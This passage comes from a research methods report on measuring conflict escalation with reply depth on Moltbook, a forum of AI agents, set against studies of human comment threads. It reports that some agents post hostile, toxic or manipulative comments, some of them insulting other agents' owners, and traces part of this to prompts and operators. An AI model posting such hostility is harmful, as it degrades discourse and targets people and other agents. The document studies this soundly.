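Suppose a Moltbook study follows this procedure and finds that conflict rises by half a point per reply level. That number says little about AI agents until we know what people do in similar threads. Most people would guess that human threads get worse too, since online arguments have a reputation for deteriorating. The reputation mixes up three claims:

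- Longer threads are more toxic than shorter ones.
- Comments deep in a thread are more toxic than comments near the top.
- Toxic parents draw toxic replies more often than other parents do.

Research on human threads supports the claims about long threads and toxic parent comments fairly well. It gives much less support to the claim about reply depth, which matters most for judging escalation on an agent forum.

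### Long threads

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on thread length. It covers about 500 million comments in 25 data sets from Facebook, Gab, Reddit, Telegram, Twitter, Usenet, Voat and YouTube, the oldest from 1989. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6. In almost every data set, the share of toxic comments rose with the number of comments in the thread. It fell only in Usenet's politics group. When the researchers shuffled the toxicity labels, the rise nearly always disappeared.

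Saveski and colleagues found the same on Twitter, in 1.18 million conversations that began with tweets by or about five American news outlets and the candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. They also used Perspective, with a cutoff of 0.531 that they chose by comparing its scores with human labels.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With human labels, the rise on news comments is a tiny 0.15 points per doubling of thread size. Yue and Vance get a slope 12.7 times as steep when Claude Haiku labels the same comments.

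Some other results that seem to support the claim mostly follow from arithmetic. Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2021), in *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, collected 85,389 Twitter conversations from April 2020, each made up of a tweet and its direct replies within 48 hours. Conversations with at least one toxic tweet averaged 5.19 tweets, and the others averaged 2.37. A gap like this is expected because, as explained earlier, longer conversations have more chances to contain a toxic tweet. Among the conversations with a toxic tweet, those with a higher share of toxic tweets were shorter. This is also expected, since one toxic tweet makes up half of a conversation of two and a twentieth of a conversation of 20.

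On GitHub, where programmers discuss bugs and proposed changes to software, toxic conversations are only slightly longer than others. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, used a small language model to label 124,757 conversations, then reviewed by hand the 1,874 labels that a second model marked as doubtful. They found 946 toxic conversations (0.76 percent), with a median of four comments, compared with three for the rest. An earlier study of 898 conversations found a larger gap, with medians of 11 and six.

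Avalle and colleagues suggest that longer threads are more toxic because controversial subjects attract both more comments and more insults. In four data sets, they could estimate users' political leanings from the news outlets those users liked, shared or commented on. The larger the thread, the more widely its participants' leanings differed, and toxicity rose along with the disagreement. This resembles the earlier example, in which heated threads grow larger than calm ones but do not become more heated as they grow.

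### Later comments and deeper comments

Avalle and colleagues found no consistent rise in toxicity over the course of long threads. They divided the threads into 21 chronological intervals and calculated the share of toxic comments in each. The fitted change from start to end ranged from −1.2 to +1.5 percentage points across data sets, with a median of +0.2. In threads of six to 20 comments, the last three comments scored about the same as the first three.

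On CNN's website, readers flagged posts slightly less often later in a discussion. Cheng and colleagues analyzed 16.5 million posts from December 2012 to August 2013, of which readers flagged 3.5 percent as abusive. In discussions that began with a flagged post, readers flagged 3.1 percent of the posts that followed from other users, and 2.1 percent of those in the second half. In matched discussions with an unflagged first post, the figures were 1.7 and 1.3 percent. Part of the decline may be because fewer readers get that far.

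These results concern the order in which comments arrived, not their reply depth. Deep comments tend to arrive late, so such flat lines make a steep rise in hostility with depth unlikely, but a small rise could go unnoticed.

*Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (Shankaran and Sharma, 2024) measured toxicity by reply depth in the top 100 posts from each of eight Reddit communities that tolerate profanity, with 1.1 million comments in total. It scored the comments with a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written, often subtle hate speech, and followed each thread's branches down to level 10, which only 26,958 of 758,519 branches exceed. Average toxicity leveled off after about three levels, whether or not the thread started with a toxic post. In r/4chan, it was high at the top and fell steadily. The paper shows these trends only as curves, without values or margins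 of error for each level, so readers cannot calculate a depth slope from it. The classifier is also a weak point, because it agreed with Perspective at a kappa of 0.6 and the paper reports no comparison with human labels.

Twitter conversations with long exchanges were if anything more civil than conversations of similar size in which most people answered one tweet. Saveski and colleagues found deeper reply trees in toxic conversations, but this may only reflect the size of those conversations. Their results for the Wiener index, the average number of reply steps between any two tweets in a conversation, are more informative. The index is low if everyone answers the opening tweet and high if people go back and forth in a long chain. Among midterm conversations of similar size, those with a higher index were less toxic. The same was true of the larger news conversations, but the smaller ones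 showed no relationship.

GitHub seems to show the opposite pattern. Its comments don't form reply trees, so Rahman and colleagues linked two participants whenever one mentioned the other by name, then measured the longest chain of links.

| Longest mention chain | Conversations | Toxic share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 86,179 | 0.71% |
| 1 | 31,478 | 0.77% |
| 2 | 5,827 | 1.05% |
| 3 | 1,016 | 2.46% |
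| 4 or more | 257 | 3.11% |

The last row contains eight toxic conversations, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 6 percent. A long chain also requires several comments, which again means more chances for a toxic one. The table doesn't adjust for this or show where in the conversation the toxic comment was.

Some collections of human threads do become much more hostile toward the end, because researchers selected threads that did. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, started from about 50 million conversations on Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. They used Perspective to find conversations that began politely and later turned toxic, and kept those in which three crowd workers all judged the last comment to be a personal attack. They paired each of these with a conversation from the same talk page that stayed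 civil, so half of the 1,270 conversations in the dataset end in an attack. The conversations average 4.6 comments. On Wikipedia as a whole, only about one percent of comments are antisocial.

The collection is better suited to studying how trouble starts. Conversations that opened with hedged remarks such as "it seems" stayed civil more often than those that opened with forceful questions or direct address. The word "you" is therefore of some help in predicting where a conversation is heading, even if it isn't toxic in itself. Yue and Vance found that hostility rose within Gab and Reddit threads, but those threads have a similar problem, since the people who collected them searched for hate keywords.

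In ordinary news comments labeled by humans, toxicity falls slightly with reply depth. No study discussed here shows a clear rise from one reply level to the next in ordinary human threads once posts are excluded and thread size is accounted for.

Measurements of how toxicity changes with reply depth have to exclude posts, because posts can be very different from comments. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) gives average toxicity scores for Voat, a defunct and loosely moderated site similar to Reddit: 0.031 for posts and 0.189 for comments. A slope that starts at depth 0, where the posts are, would make Voat conversations appear to turn toxic rapidly. In the simulated forum that the same paper compares with Voat, toxicity had a correlation of 0.12 with depth, but shuffling the depths gave the same correlation, so it came entirely from the difference between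 posts and comments.

### Replies to toxic parents

Several studies with different labelers agree that toxic messages draw more toxic replies.

| Data | Labeler | Toxic after a toxic parent | Toxic after another parent | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, news outlets (Saveski and colleagues) | Perspective | 30% | 18% | 1.65 |
| Twitter, midterm candidates (Saveski and colleagues) | Perspective | 27% | 16% | 1.64 |
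| Reddit (Shankaran and Sharma) | ToxiGen classifier | 27.9% | 19.3% | 1.45 |
| CNN (Cheng and colleagues) | Readers' flags | 9.6% | 5.9% | 1.63 |

The CNN row covers all later posts below a flagged or unflagged top-level comment, not just direct replies, but leaves out posts by that comment's author. Shankaran and Sharma say they excluded r/RoastMe, where people post photographs of themselves and ask for insults, from this part of their analysis. But the Reddit counts add up only if they include that community, which supplies 14 percent of the comments in their data.

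The similarity between the ratios doesn't mean much. As described earlier, just using more raters per comment changes the ratio for news comments by more than the ratios in this table differ.

These rates give a rough forecast of how toxicity should change with depth. By the earlier formula for the settling point, the toxic share on Reddit should settle at 0.193 / (1 − 0.279 + 0.193), or 21.1 percent. Under a harmless post, 19.3 percent of comments would be toxic at depth 1, 21.0 percent at depth 2 and 21.1 percent from depth 3 on. The two Twitter data sets would settle at 20.5 and 18.0 percent. If only the parent matters and toxic comments get as many replies as others, toxicity would rise by only about two points and stop rising within two or three levels, even if the whole association were contagion. This fits the curves that Shankaran and Sharma found, and it explains how people can answer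 insults with insults without their threads growing steadily more toxic.

Messages above the parent probably matter too. Shankaran and Sharma also predicted each comment's toxicity from the scores of the five messages above it. The parent had the largest coefficient, 0.114, followed by the grandparent with 0.097. The three messages above those had coefficients between 0.025 and 0.046, so the four older messages have a larger combined coefficient than the parent. People may be reacting to the whole exchange they have just read, but a shared topic would produce the same result. So would errors in the parent's score, because the older messages would then help to indicate the branch's true toxicity.

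The paper's main evidence for contagion is a correlation of about 0.63 between a comment's toxicity and the toxicity of the branch that grows from it. The measure for the branch includes the comment itself, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

A larger effect reported on Twitter has the same flaw. Salehabadi and colleagues found that when the first reply to a conversation's first toxic tweet was also toxic, the average toxicity of what followed was 0.91, compared with 0.03 when it wasn't. The calculation covers all 12,999 conversations with such a reply, but many of them are just one tweet and one reply. Nothing follows the reply in those, so the average must include the reply itself, which makes it 1 or 0 by definition. A simpler count from the same data is more informative. Of the 12,999 replies, 3,220 (25 percent) were toxic, compared with 11 percent of all tweets in the sample.

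Toxicity was also lower among people with closer ties. In the news data of Saveski and colleagues, 18 percent of replies to non-toxic tweets were toxic if neither person followed the other, and 12 percent if they followed each other. When the parent tweet was toxic, the rate fell from 31.5 percent for people with one friend in common to 20.6 percent for people with 100. Similarly, on GitHub, 0.21 percent of conversations were toxic when only a project's own contributors commented, compared with 1.12 percent when contributors and outsiders wrote roughly equal shares. Agents that keep no memory between sessions meet as strangers nearly every time, so they should probably be compared with human strangers.

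### The trolling experiment

Unlike these studies, Cheng and colleagues' experiment with troll and harmless opening comments, described earlier, controlled which comments people saw. It is the best evidence that toxic comments cause more toxic comments.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who received two dollars and had to write at least one comment. They first had five minutes for a 15-question quiz and then saw how their score compared with a supposed average of eight. People averaged 11.2 correct answers on the easy version and 1.9 on the hard one. The hard quiz left people angrier, more tense and more tired, according to a mood questionnaire. About 21 people took part in each discussion, and they could reply to each other and vote.

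Two experts who didn't know which condition a comment came from then judged whether it was trolling. They counted comments that were offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke, so an off-topic remark about another candidate qualified. This category is broader than toxicity, which helps explain the high rates.

| | Harmless opening | Troll opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

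The hard quiz raised the odds of trolling by 89 percent, more than the 68 percent reported earlier for the troll opening. The statistical model includes an interaction between the two, so the 68 percent applies only to people who had taken the easy quiz. The published standard error implies a range of about 7 to 164 percent for that estimate. The troll opening seems to have had a somewhat larger effect on people in a bad mood, but that difference could be chance.

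In real CNN discussions, readers flagged 7.1 percent of later posts when they had flagged all of the first three, compared with 1.7 percent when they had flagged none of the three. That is 4.4 times the odds, compared with 1.7 times in the experiment with three troll comments. Some of the gap may come from differences between the experiment's paid participants and CNN's readers, but a good part of it probably comes from inflammatory articles and like-minded commenters rather than contagion. A large reply risk ratio on an agent forum would probably shrink by a similar amount if researchers assigned the opening comments at random.

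The CNN data also suggest that people carry hostility from one thread into another. Cheng and colleagues found that after their first flagged post, people had a 4.6 percent chance of another flag in their next discussion, with different participants, compared with 2.1 percent for similar people who hadn't been flagged. The flagged people's chance was lower if they waited at least ten minutes before posting again. An agent that starts each session afresh can't carry hostility over in this way unless its prompt or saved notes preserve something of the earlier quarrel.

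### Upvotes

Approval from other readers could encourage toxic commenters, but these data show little sign of such approval. In the experiment, 36 percent of votes on the troll openings were upvotes, compared with 90 percent on the harmless ones. On CNN, 58 percent of votes on flagged posts were downvotes, compared with 30 percent on other posts. Avalle and colleagues found that the average number of likes or upvotes never increased with toxicity above their cutoff of 0.6.

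Downvotes may not help much either. Cheng and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which people who received downvotes went on to write posts that drew more downvotes, and also downvoted others more. Sorting comments by votes will hide some toxic ones from later readers, but the downvotes may make the people who wrote them behave worse.

### A fair baseline for agents

Setting a published human toxicity figure next to a new one from Moltbook would mostly show differences in method. In Saveski and colleagues' data, 16 to 30 percent of Twitter replies are toxic, while Avalle and colleagues classify 7 to 8 percent of Twitter comments as toxic. Both used Perspective, but with different cutoffs and samples.

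The human threads need new labels from the same labeler as the agent threads, with the same prompt, cutoff and model version. Perspective's closure makes relabeling the only option. The same labeler can still make different errors on human and agent text, so correcting those errors requires labels from human annotators for both forums.

Topic matters at least as much. Within Reddit, Avalle and colleagues found that 1 percent of comments about science and 9 percent of comments about news were toxic. A forum where agents mostly discuss software and their own failures will look much less toxic than a political forum, so programming communities are a better comparison. Their toxicity rates can be very low, as GitHub conversations show. Agents' posts about their owners and about humans are harder to match. Employees' complaints about their managers might serve as a comparison for conflict and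 toxicity, but stance toward humans has no human equivalent, because people who write about humanity are writing about themselves.

A long comment has more room for an insult than a short one, and its length may also affect how the labeler rates it. The median Reddit comment in Shankaran and Sharma's data has 16 words. If agents write several times as much, researchers should compare comments of similar length or weight the human comments to match the agents' mix of lengths. It also makes sense to report the unadjusted result, because writing at length may be one way agents keep a conversation calm.

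The depth range should start at depth 1 for both human and agent threads and end where the agent data become sparse, which on Moltbook happens after a few levels. Researchers also have to choose both sets of threads by the same rule. Reddit's 100 most popular posts aren't a fair match for a random sample of Moltbook posts, and neither are threads found by searching for hate speech. Comparing within-thread slopes helps, but it doesn't correct for selecting threads by how they ended.

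Moderation is the hardest condition to match. Moderators deleted 23 percent of the posts in the CNN data, and Cheng and colleagues could study those posts only because the company hosting the comments supplied a complete record. A researcher who downloads an old thread from a public page usually sees only what the moderators left. If the moderators removed the worst comments deep in the thread, the researcher would miss a real escalation among people, and agents on a less strictly moderated site would seem uniquely prone to it.

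Using a site with little moderation only partly solves the problem of deleted comments, because people choose where to post, and a site that promises free speech attracts a particular crowd. In discussions of news, 19 percent of comments on Voat were toxic, compared with 9 percent on Reddit and 6 percent on Facebook, which fits the differences in their rules. But on Telegram, which also has loose rules, the figure was 2 percent. It would be better to use human data that include deleted comments and the time of each deletion, since a comment that stayed up for a day could still influence the replies.

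None of the human data sets described here meets all these conditions. A new comparison would also need more human labels than a study of Moltbook alone, because it would have to estimate the difference between two corrected slopes. If each slope has a margin of error of half a point per level, their difference has a margin of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the half-point rise the comparison was meant to explain.

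## Which agent comments end up deep in a thread

Measuring escalation requires comments several levels below the post, and Moltbook has few of them. In the Passau corpus, 519,297 posts have at least one comment, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 444,668 of these threads (85.6 percent) stop at depth 1. About 72,300 more stop at depth 2. About 2,345 threads, or 0.5 percent, reach depth 3 or deeper, and the deepest comment is at depth 47.

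Comments deep in a thread aren't a random sample of what agents would say in a long conversation. A thread reaches depth 3 only if an agent notices and answers a comment, and then an agent notices and answers that reply. If hostile comments are noticed and answered more or less often than others, the hostile share will change with depth even if no agent changes its tone.

### How deep the threads are

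The earliest figures come from the site's first three and a half days. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted 115,031 comments with a mean depth of 1.07 and a maximum of 5, whereas human Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of 10 or more once a conversation develops. Only 6.5 percent of the comments had a reply. Holtz collected the data on January 31, and half of the comments were from the day before, so some threads may have become deeper later.

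Other studies give very different figures, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Unit counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holtz | All comments | About 7% at depth 2 or deeper |
| Ben chaabane and colleagues | All comments | 12.8% "later replies", presumably at depth 2 or deeper |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Threads with a comment | 14.4% reach depth 2, 0.5% reach depth 3 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Threads with 25 to 99 comments | 86.8% reach depth 2, at least half reach depth 3 |
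| Feng and colleagues | Not stated | 0.5% with "depth ≥ 2" |

Busy threads are a little deeper than quiet ones, but the main difference is that they are wider. De Marzo and colleagues found that a thread's maximum depth grows roughly with the 0.1 power of its number of comments, so a thread with ten times as many comments is about 26 percent deeper. Their busy threads have a median maximum depth of 3, and few go deeper than 7.

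Their figures are hard to reconcile with the Passau ones. If half of the busy threads in the Passau corpus also reached depth 3, the corpus could contain at most about 4,700 busy threads, which seems far too few for 6.7 million comments. Two things probably contribute to the discrepancy. Agents may have begun to answer each other more often after March 9, when the Passau data end; De Marzo and colleagues report that the distribution of depths had one peak at launch and two over the longer period. The Passau crawler also missed some nested comments, which makes threads look flatter than they are.

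The 0.5 percent reported by Feng and colleagues is the most puzzling figure. They define "depth ≥ 2" as "replies to replies" but don't state what the percentage is of. If they divided by all posts, including the 65.6 percent without comments, the comparable Passau figure would be 5.7 percent, still eleven times as high. They may also have numbered the levels differently. If they don't count a reply to a top-level comment as a reply to a reply, their figure refers to depth 3 in the numbering used here, where the Passau corpus also has 0.5 percent.

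Gaps in coverage could also have lowered Feng and colleagues' depth figure. The largest source of comments in MoltNet covers only February 1 to 11, and its data for the rest of the month come from the Observatory Archive, which lacks comments for most posts. The only source they describe as having complete comment trees ends on January 31. Anyone using the figure should recalculate it from the parent links.

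### How precise a slope can be

The Passau counts allow a rough calculation of how precisely one could measure escalation. Assume that

- every thread has exactly one comment at each level it reaches,
- no thread goes deeper than level 3,
- 5 percent of comments are hostile at every level,
- all labels are correct, and
- the labels of different comments are independent.

The margin of error for the change from one level to the next is then 1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / n), where n is the number of threads that reach the deeper level. It is ±0.22 percentage points from depth 1 to depth 2, with about 74,600 threads, and ±1.25 points from depth 2 to depth 3, with 2,345 threads. A one-point rise at depth 3, a fifth of the starting level of 5%, could therefore go undetected.

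The within-thread slope hides this problem. Its margin of error is only ±0.21 points per level when calculated from all these threads, but the threads that stop at depth 2 supply 89 percent of the weight. The slope therefore mainly describes the first reply to a comment, and a sharp rise at the next level would hardly affect it.

The thread that reaches depth 47 causes the opposite problem, because it could outweigh thousands of short threads. A thread's weight in the slope is the sum of (dᵢ − d̄ₜ)² over its comments. A thread with one comment at each of three levels has a weight of 2, so the 2,345 such threads have a total weight of 4,690. An unbroken chain of 47 comments would have a weight of 8,648. Capping depth at 10 would reduce that to 242.

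Real threads often have several comments at depth 1, which narrows the margins somewhat, but labeling errors and accounts that appear in many threads widen them.

### What agents see

An agent can reply only to what the site shows it. Moltbook's early interface documentation lists four sort orders for the post feed ("hot", "new", "top" and "rising") and three for comments ("top", "new" and "controversial"). A later version of Moltbook's skill file keeps the four feed orders but lists "best", "new" and "old" for comments. This version includes features that Zerhoudi and colleagues date to late February and about March 1, so it must be from March or later. Its default comment order is "best", which puts the comments with the most upvotes first. A request returns 35 top-level comments by default, or up to 100 if the agent asks for more, each with all the replies beneath it. Neither document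 gives the formula for "hot" or "rising".

In the Passau corpus, 97.3 percent of comments have no upvotes, so sorting by upvotes leaves nearly all of them tied. The skill file doesn't specify how Moltbook breaks ties. In a thread with 200 top-level comments, the tie-breaking rule may determine which 35 an agent sees.

If agents upvote hostile comments, more replies will appear beneath them, which raises the depth slope, while upvoting friendly comments lowers it. Votes do little to hide hostility. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 0.31 percent of votes on posts were downvotes, with a slightly lower share in large discussions than in small ones. Jiang and colleagues found that posts with many upvotes often had many downvotes too. If provocative posts rise in the feed and attract quarrelsome replies, their threads will have more chances to become deep, which raises the pooled slope but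 not the within-thread slope.

Early comments may also have an advantage. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the first comment gets the largest share of the nested replies 17.5 percent of the time, which they interpret as a first-mover advantage. Whether it is one depends on how many top-level comments compete, and the median thread has only two commenters. With ten top-level comments, each would get the largest share 10 percent of the time by chance, but with three the figure would be 33 percent, and 17.5 percent would be a disadvantage.

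If early comments do attract more replies, the slope depends on what the fastest agents write. More than half of first comments arrive within a minute of the post, so many must come from automated responders. Some of these responders are friendly. Holtz found 1,557 copies of a message that begins "this hits different". If replies gather under such messages, deep comments will mostly descend from harmless comments, and the slope will be too low. Fast accounts that post insults would make it too high.

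### Which messages get answers

In the data of Ben chaabane and colleagues, negative posts draw 3.60 times as many comments as neutral ones and account for 24 percent of all comments. If the comments under negative posts are also more hostile, the pooled slope is too high, as in the earlier example of calm and heated threads. The size of the bias depends on how much deeper the extra comments make threads. In busy threads, depth grows as the 0.1 power of the number of comments, so 3.60 times as many comments add only about 14 percent to the depth. Extra comments matter more in small threads, because a thread needs at least two comments to reach depth 2 and the average neutral post gets fewer than one.

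The within-thread slope avoids this bias, but differences in which comments get replies can still distort it. Feng and colleagues found that most comments containing conflict received no reply, and they concluded that agents tend to disengage from hostility. However, 93.5 percent of all comments in Holtz's data received no reply, so the finding needs to be compared with the reply rate for ordinary comments. If agents do avoid hostile comments, branches that begin with hostility will end at depth 1 and the slope will be too low. If hostile comments attract extra replies, as negative posts do, the slope will be too high.

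In 91.4 percent of the Passau threads, the post's author never wrote a comment. So when a commenter insults the author, the agent with the most obvious reason to reply usually doesn't, and a quarrel that might have continued to depth 6 ends at depth 1. This lowers the slope compared with a forum where authors return to their threads. The later skill file gives high priority to replying to comments on one's own posts, so the number of quarrels that end early may differ between months.

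When a post's author returns to reply, hostility can also appear to change with depth even though no agent has changed its behavior. In an exchange between the author and one commenter, the commenter writes at depths 1, 3 and 5, and the author at depths 2 and 4. Suppose the commenter is always rude and the author is always polite. The slope of hostility against depth is zero if the exchange stops at depth 3, but −20 points per level if it stops at depth 4. With a rude author and a polite commenter, the second slope would be +20. These slopes won't cancel out over many threads if the same side usually writes the last comment. Comparing each agent only with its own earlier comments in the thread avoids the problem.

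### Accounts that dominate threads

In 39.5 percent of the commented threads in the Passau corpus, one agent other than the post's author wrote more than half of the comments. As worded, this figure includes threads with a single comment, so it exaggerates how often one agent takes over a discussion. In a stricter count, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 58,747 monologues of at least five comments by other agents, compared with 4,954 monologues by the post's author.

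How such accounts affect the slope depends on where they comment. Much of the automated material seems to be at depth 1, since 97.1 percent of the links in comments are there. Twenty harmless advertisements from one account would lower the hostile share at depth 1 and make the thread seem to become more hostile further down, while 20 insults there would make it seem to calm down. An account that keeps replying to itself creates a long chain in one tone, which by itself changes the slope little but makes the estimate look much more precise than it is.

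Removing these threads is risky too. De Marzo and colleagues treat a post as flooded if fewer than half of its comments are unique or if it has fewer than one distinct author per five comments. If either criterion is enough, the filter removes every thread in which two agents exchange more than ten comments and nobody else joins. Those threads are some of the best examples of sustained conversation on the site, and removing them hides a rise in hostility with depth if many are quarrels, or a fall if the agents mostly thank each other.

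Unsafe content is even more concentrated. In the Passau labels, ten accounts, or 0.03 percent of the authors in that part of the data, wrote 20.5 percent of the items marked toxic, manipulative or malicious (141,258 of 688,418). Their posts and comments received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so other agents evidently did little to discourage them.

The exact share is doubtful because the labels are unreliable, as described earlier, and repeated comments make this worse. The account with the most unsafe items writes nearly identical comments, which the similarity method will usually label the same way, so one wrong decision about its standard text could add thousands of unsafe items to the count.

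Even so, a few accounts could create a trend. Suppose ordinary agents write hostile comments 5 percent of the time at every depth, and ten accounts that write only hostile comments supply a tenth of the comments at depth 1 and none deeper. The hostile share is then 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 5% = 14.5 percent at depth 1 and 5 percent at depth 2, a fall of 9.5 points even though no agent became less hostile. If the ten accounts wrote only nested replies, hostility would seem to rise with depth. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't report the depths at which such accounts comment.

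### Missing comments

Some comments are missing from the collected data, and deep ones are especially easy to lose because placing a comment at depth 5 requires every comment between it and the post. If each comment has a 10 percent chance of being missing, independently of the others, the chance that a comment is usable is 90 percent at depth 1, 73 percent (0.9³) at depth 3, and 59 percent at depth 5. Losses unrelated to hostility make the slope less precise but don't bias it. If hostile comments go missing more often, the replies beneath them also drop out of the analysis.

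Much of the missing data is due to the interface. The regular Passau crawl, for example, couldn't page through nested comments. De Marzo and colleagues report a limit of 100 comments per request, down from 1,000 in the first days, so they guarantee complete threads only for those with fewer than 100 comments. Under the design in the later skill file, a crawler that reads only the first page gets the top-level comments with the most upvotes and everything beneath them, but misses whole branches under less popular comments. A fall in measured depth after the change could therefore come from the crawler.

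The Konstanz crawl also missed about 15 percent of new posts from June onward, and its comments on the oldest posts are incomplete. If the share of missing data varies over time, a change in hostility across the whole forum can look like a change with reply depth, because the deep comments that remain may come mostly from the months the crawl covered well.

Some comments are in the database but invisible on the site. Since late February, an agent that isn't on Moltbook's trusted list has had to solve a short, garbled arithmetic problem within five minutes before others can see its post or comment. Until then, the post or comment is "pending". In the week after this check began, 66.8 percent of new posts were pending, up from 28.7 percent the week before. If a data set includes pending comments, depth 1 will contain messages that no other agent could have answered. Excluding pending comments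 removes agents that are bad at the puzzle, and nobody has reported whether those agents are more hostile than others.

Deletion could bias the measurements more directly. If Moltbook removes insults before a crawler arrives, the measured share of hostile comments will be too low. If insults deep in a thread are deleted sooner than those at the top, the measured slope of hostility against depth will also be too low. The Passau crawler recorded whether an item was deleted, pending or marked as spam, but only during its later refresh pass.

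### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy is to use threads known to be complete. In the Konstanz crawl, these are the threads with fewer than 100 comments. In the Passau corpus, they are the 7,243 busy posts that the team crawled again in full. Neither group represents the whole forum. If the Passau team kept both versions of those posts, a researcher could compare them to see how many comments the regular crawl missed at each depth and whether the missing ones were more hostile. New studies should collect every thread at the same age, say 30 days after the post, so that all threads have had the same time to deepen.

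Which comments get replies still affects comparisons within the same thread. One can remove this effect by leaving out comments without replies and comparing each reply with its own parent, but the result describes only the few comments that agents chose to answer.

Researchers can use weighting to try to correct for differences in how likely comments are to get replies. They estimate each comment's chance of getting a reply from its label, position, age and author, then weight each reply by one divided by that chance for the comment it answers. In the earlier example, where hostile comments draw three times as many replies as others, the hostile share rises from 10 percent at one level to 11.25 percent at the next. Weighting counts each reply to a hostile comment a third as much as a reply to another comment, which lowers the hostile share at the next level to 7.5 percent. The unweighted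 figure correctly describes what a reader finds on the forum, while the weighted figure estimates what would happen if agents answered hostile and other comments equally often. Weighting fails for comments that no agent could see, because their chance of a reply is zero.

Controlling for author limits the influence of the dominant accounts. One option is to count at most one comment per agent at each level of a thread. Another is to give each agent its own baseline in the regression, so that an account that is equally hostile at every depth doesn't affect the slope. The earlier check, which leaves out the most active accounts, should also be done for the most hostile ones.

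A record of what each agent saw before it replied would be better than any of these corrections. Researchers could then compare the comment an agent answered with those it saw in the same session but didn't answer, and so measure directly whether hostility attracts replies. The public collections don't include such records, but Moltbook could log which comments its servers send to each agent. An easier approximation is to request a sample of active threads every few minutes in the default order and save the first page each time. This shows which comments an agent with default settings would have seen and how long each one stayed on the first page.

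## Prompts, shared instruction files and human operators

Even a complete record of what an agent read before it replied would not settle whose behavior a hostile reply reflects. Suppose an agent on Moltbook writes to another, "Your owner treats you like a toaster, and you're too dim to mind." Any of these could explain the sentence:

- The language model. Some models may answer complaints about owners this way more often than others, whoever runs them.
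- The persona prompt. OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md, in which the owner sets the agent's tone, interests and limits. An owner who writes "you are a sarcastic contrarian" will get sarcasm.
- Moltbook's instruction files. An agent that has to reply to every comment on its posts will get into arguments that it would otherwise have missed.
- A human operator. The owner may have told the agent to insult somebody, or may have written the insult.

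Agents can repeat the wording of instruction files in their posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found references to "my human" in 17.2 percent of posts from the site's first days and traced the phrase to Moltbook's skill file, where agents are encouraged to share something they helped their human with. A study of stance that treated this affectionate phrase as the models' own attitude would partly measure the effect of that suggestion.

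Personas seem to have little influence on what agents write about. Feng and colleagues compared agents' messages with their profile descriptions. Only 5.8 percent of posts and 11 percent of comments exceeded a similarity threshold that 5 percent of random pairings exceed. But an agent's public profile may differ from its private SOUL.md file, and the similarity measure mostly reflects subject matter, so a persona could still strongly affect tone.

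### Six changes to the instruction files

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 copies of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The copies cover January 30 to March 5, 2026: 27 of the skill file, 12 of the heartbeat checklist and two of the rules. They compared each copy with the one before and found six changes. They then compared the forum's activity in the seven days before and after each change, although they had only four days of data after the last one.

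| Date | Change | What moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Nothing visible |
| February 5 | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | At most 3 posts and 20 comments on an agent's first day | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
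| February 25 | Verification puzzles, looser rules on following others | All posts: 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About March 1 | A new heartbeat checklist | All posts: 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that limits and explicit checklist steps change what agents do, while general advice has little effect. For example, the skill file had long recommended upvoting, but agents rarely upvoted comments. Four days after upvoting became a checklist step in March, the share of comments with an upvote had risen only slightly, from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

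These comparisons have no control group, and other things were happening on the forum at the same time. New agents' first-day posts barely changed after February 8, so nearly the whole drop came from comments, which fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments cannot alone explain a fall that large. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 token-trading messages on February 9, 96 percent of that day's posts, so many of the new agents were probably accounts that only produced tokens. The February 14 rule also looks less effective when measured by share of posts, since cryptocurrency posts fell from 40.5 to 35.7 percent of the main community as other posts became rarer too.

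The Passau team attributes behavior to the instructions if it changed when the files did, and to the models if it stayed the same, as a flattering tone did. This is a reasonable first guess, but the files also urged agents to "be the friend who shows up". If that advice stayed in place throughout, it could equally explain a steady friendly tone. None of these before-and-after comparisons measured hostility, so the effect of the changes on hostile replies is unknown.

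### The redesign of March 2026

The old heartbeat checklist had eight steps. The new one has four, and its top priority is replying to activity on the agent's own posts. It also includes an instruction not to post just because time has passed.

The second instruction seems to have worked at once, since the number of posts halved. The first had no visible effect in the Passau data, where authors took part in 13.1 percent of threads before the redesign and 12.7 percent after it. Zerhoudi and colleagues date the redesign to about March 1 but split their data at March 5, when the Wayback Machine first saved the new version, so some of their "before" days probably came after the change. Authors also had at most four days to return to the newest threads, so data from later months could look quite different.

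If post authors did begin to return, depth slopes from before and after March 1 reflect different mixtures of agents. Suppose passing agents write hostile comments 6 percent of the time at every depth, and post authors do so 2 percent of the time. Suppose also that passing agents write all the comments at depth 1, so the hostile share there is 6 percent. If authors write 10 percent of the comments at depth 2, the hostile share there is 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 6% = 5.6 percent. If they write 70 percent, it is 3.2 percent. The slope between the two depths changes from −0.4 to −2.8 percentage points, even though neither group's hostility rate has changed.

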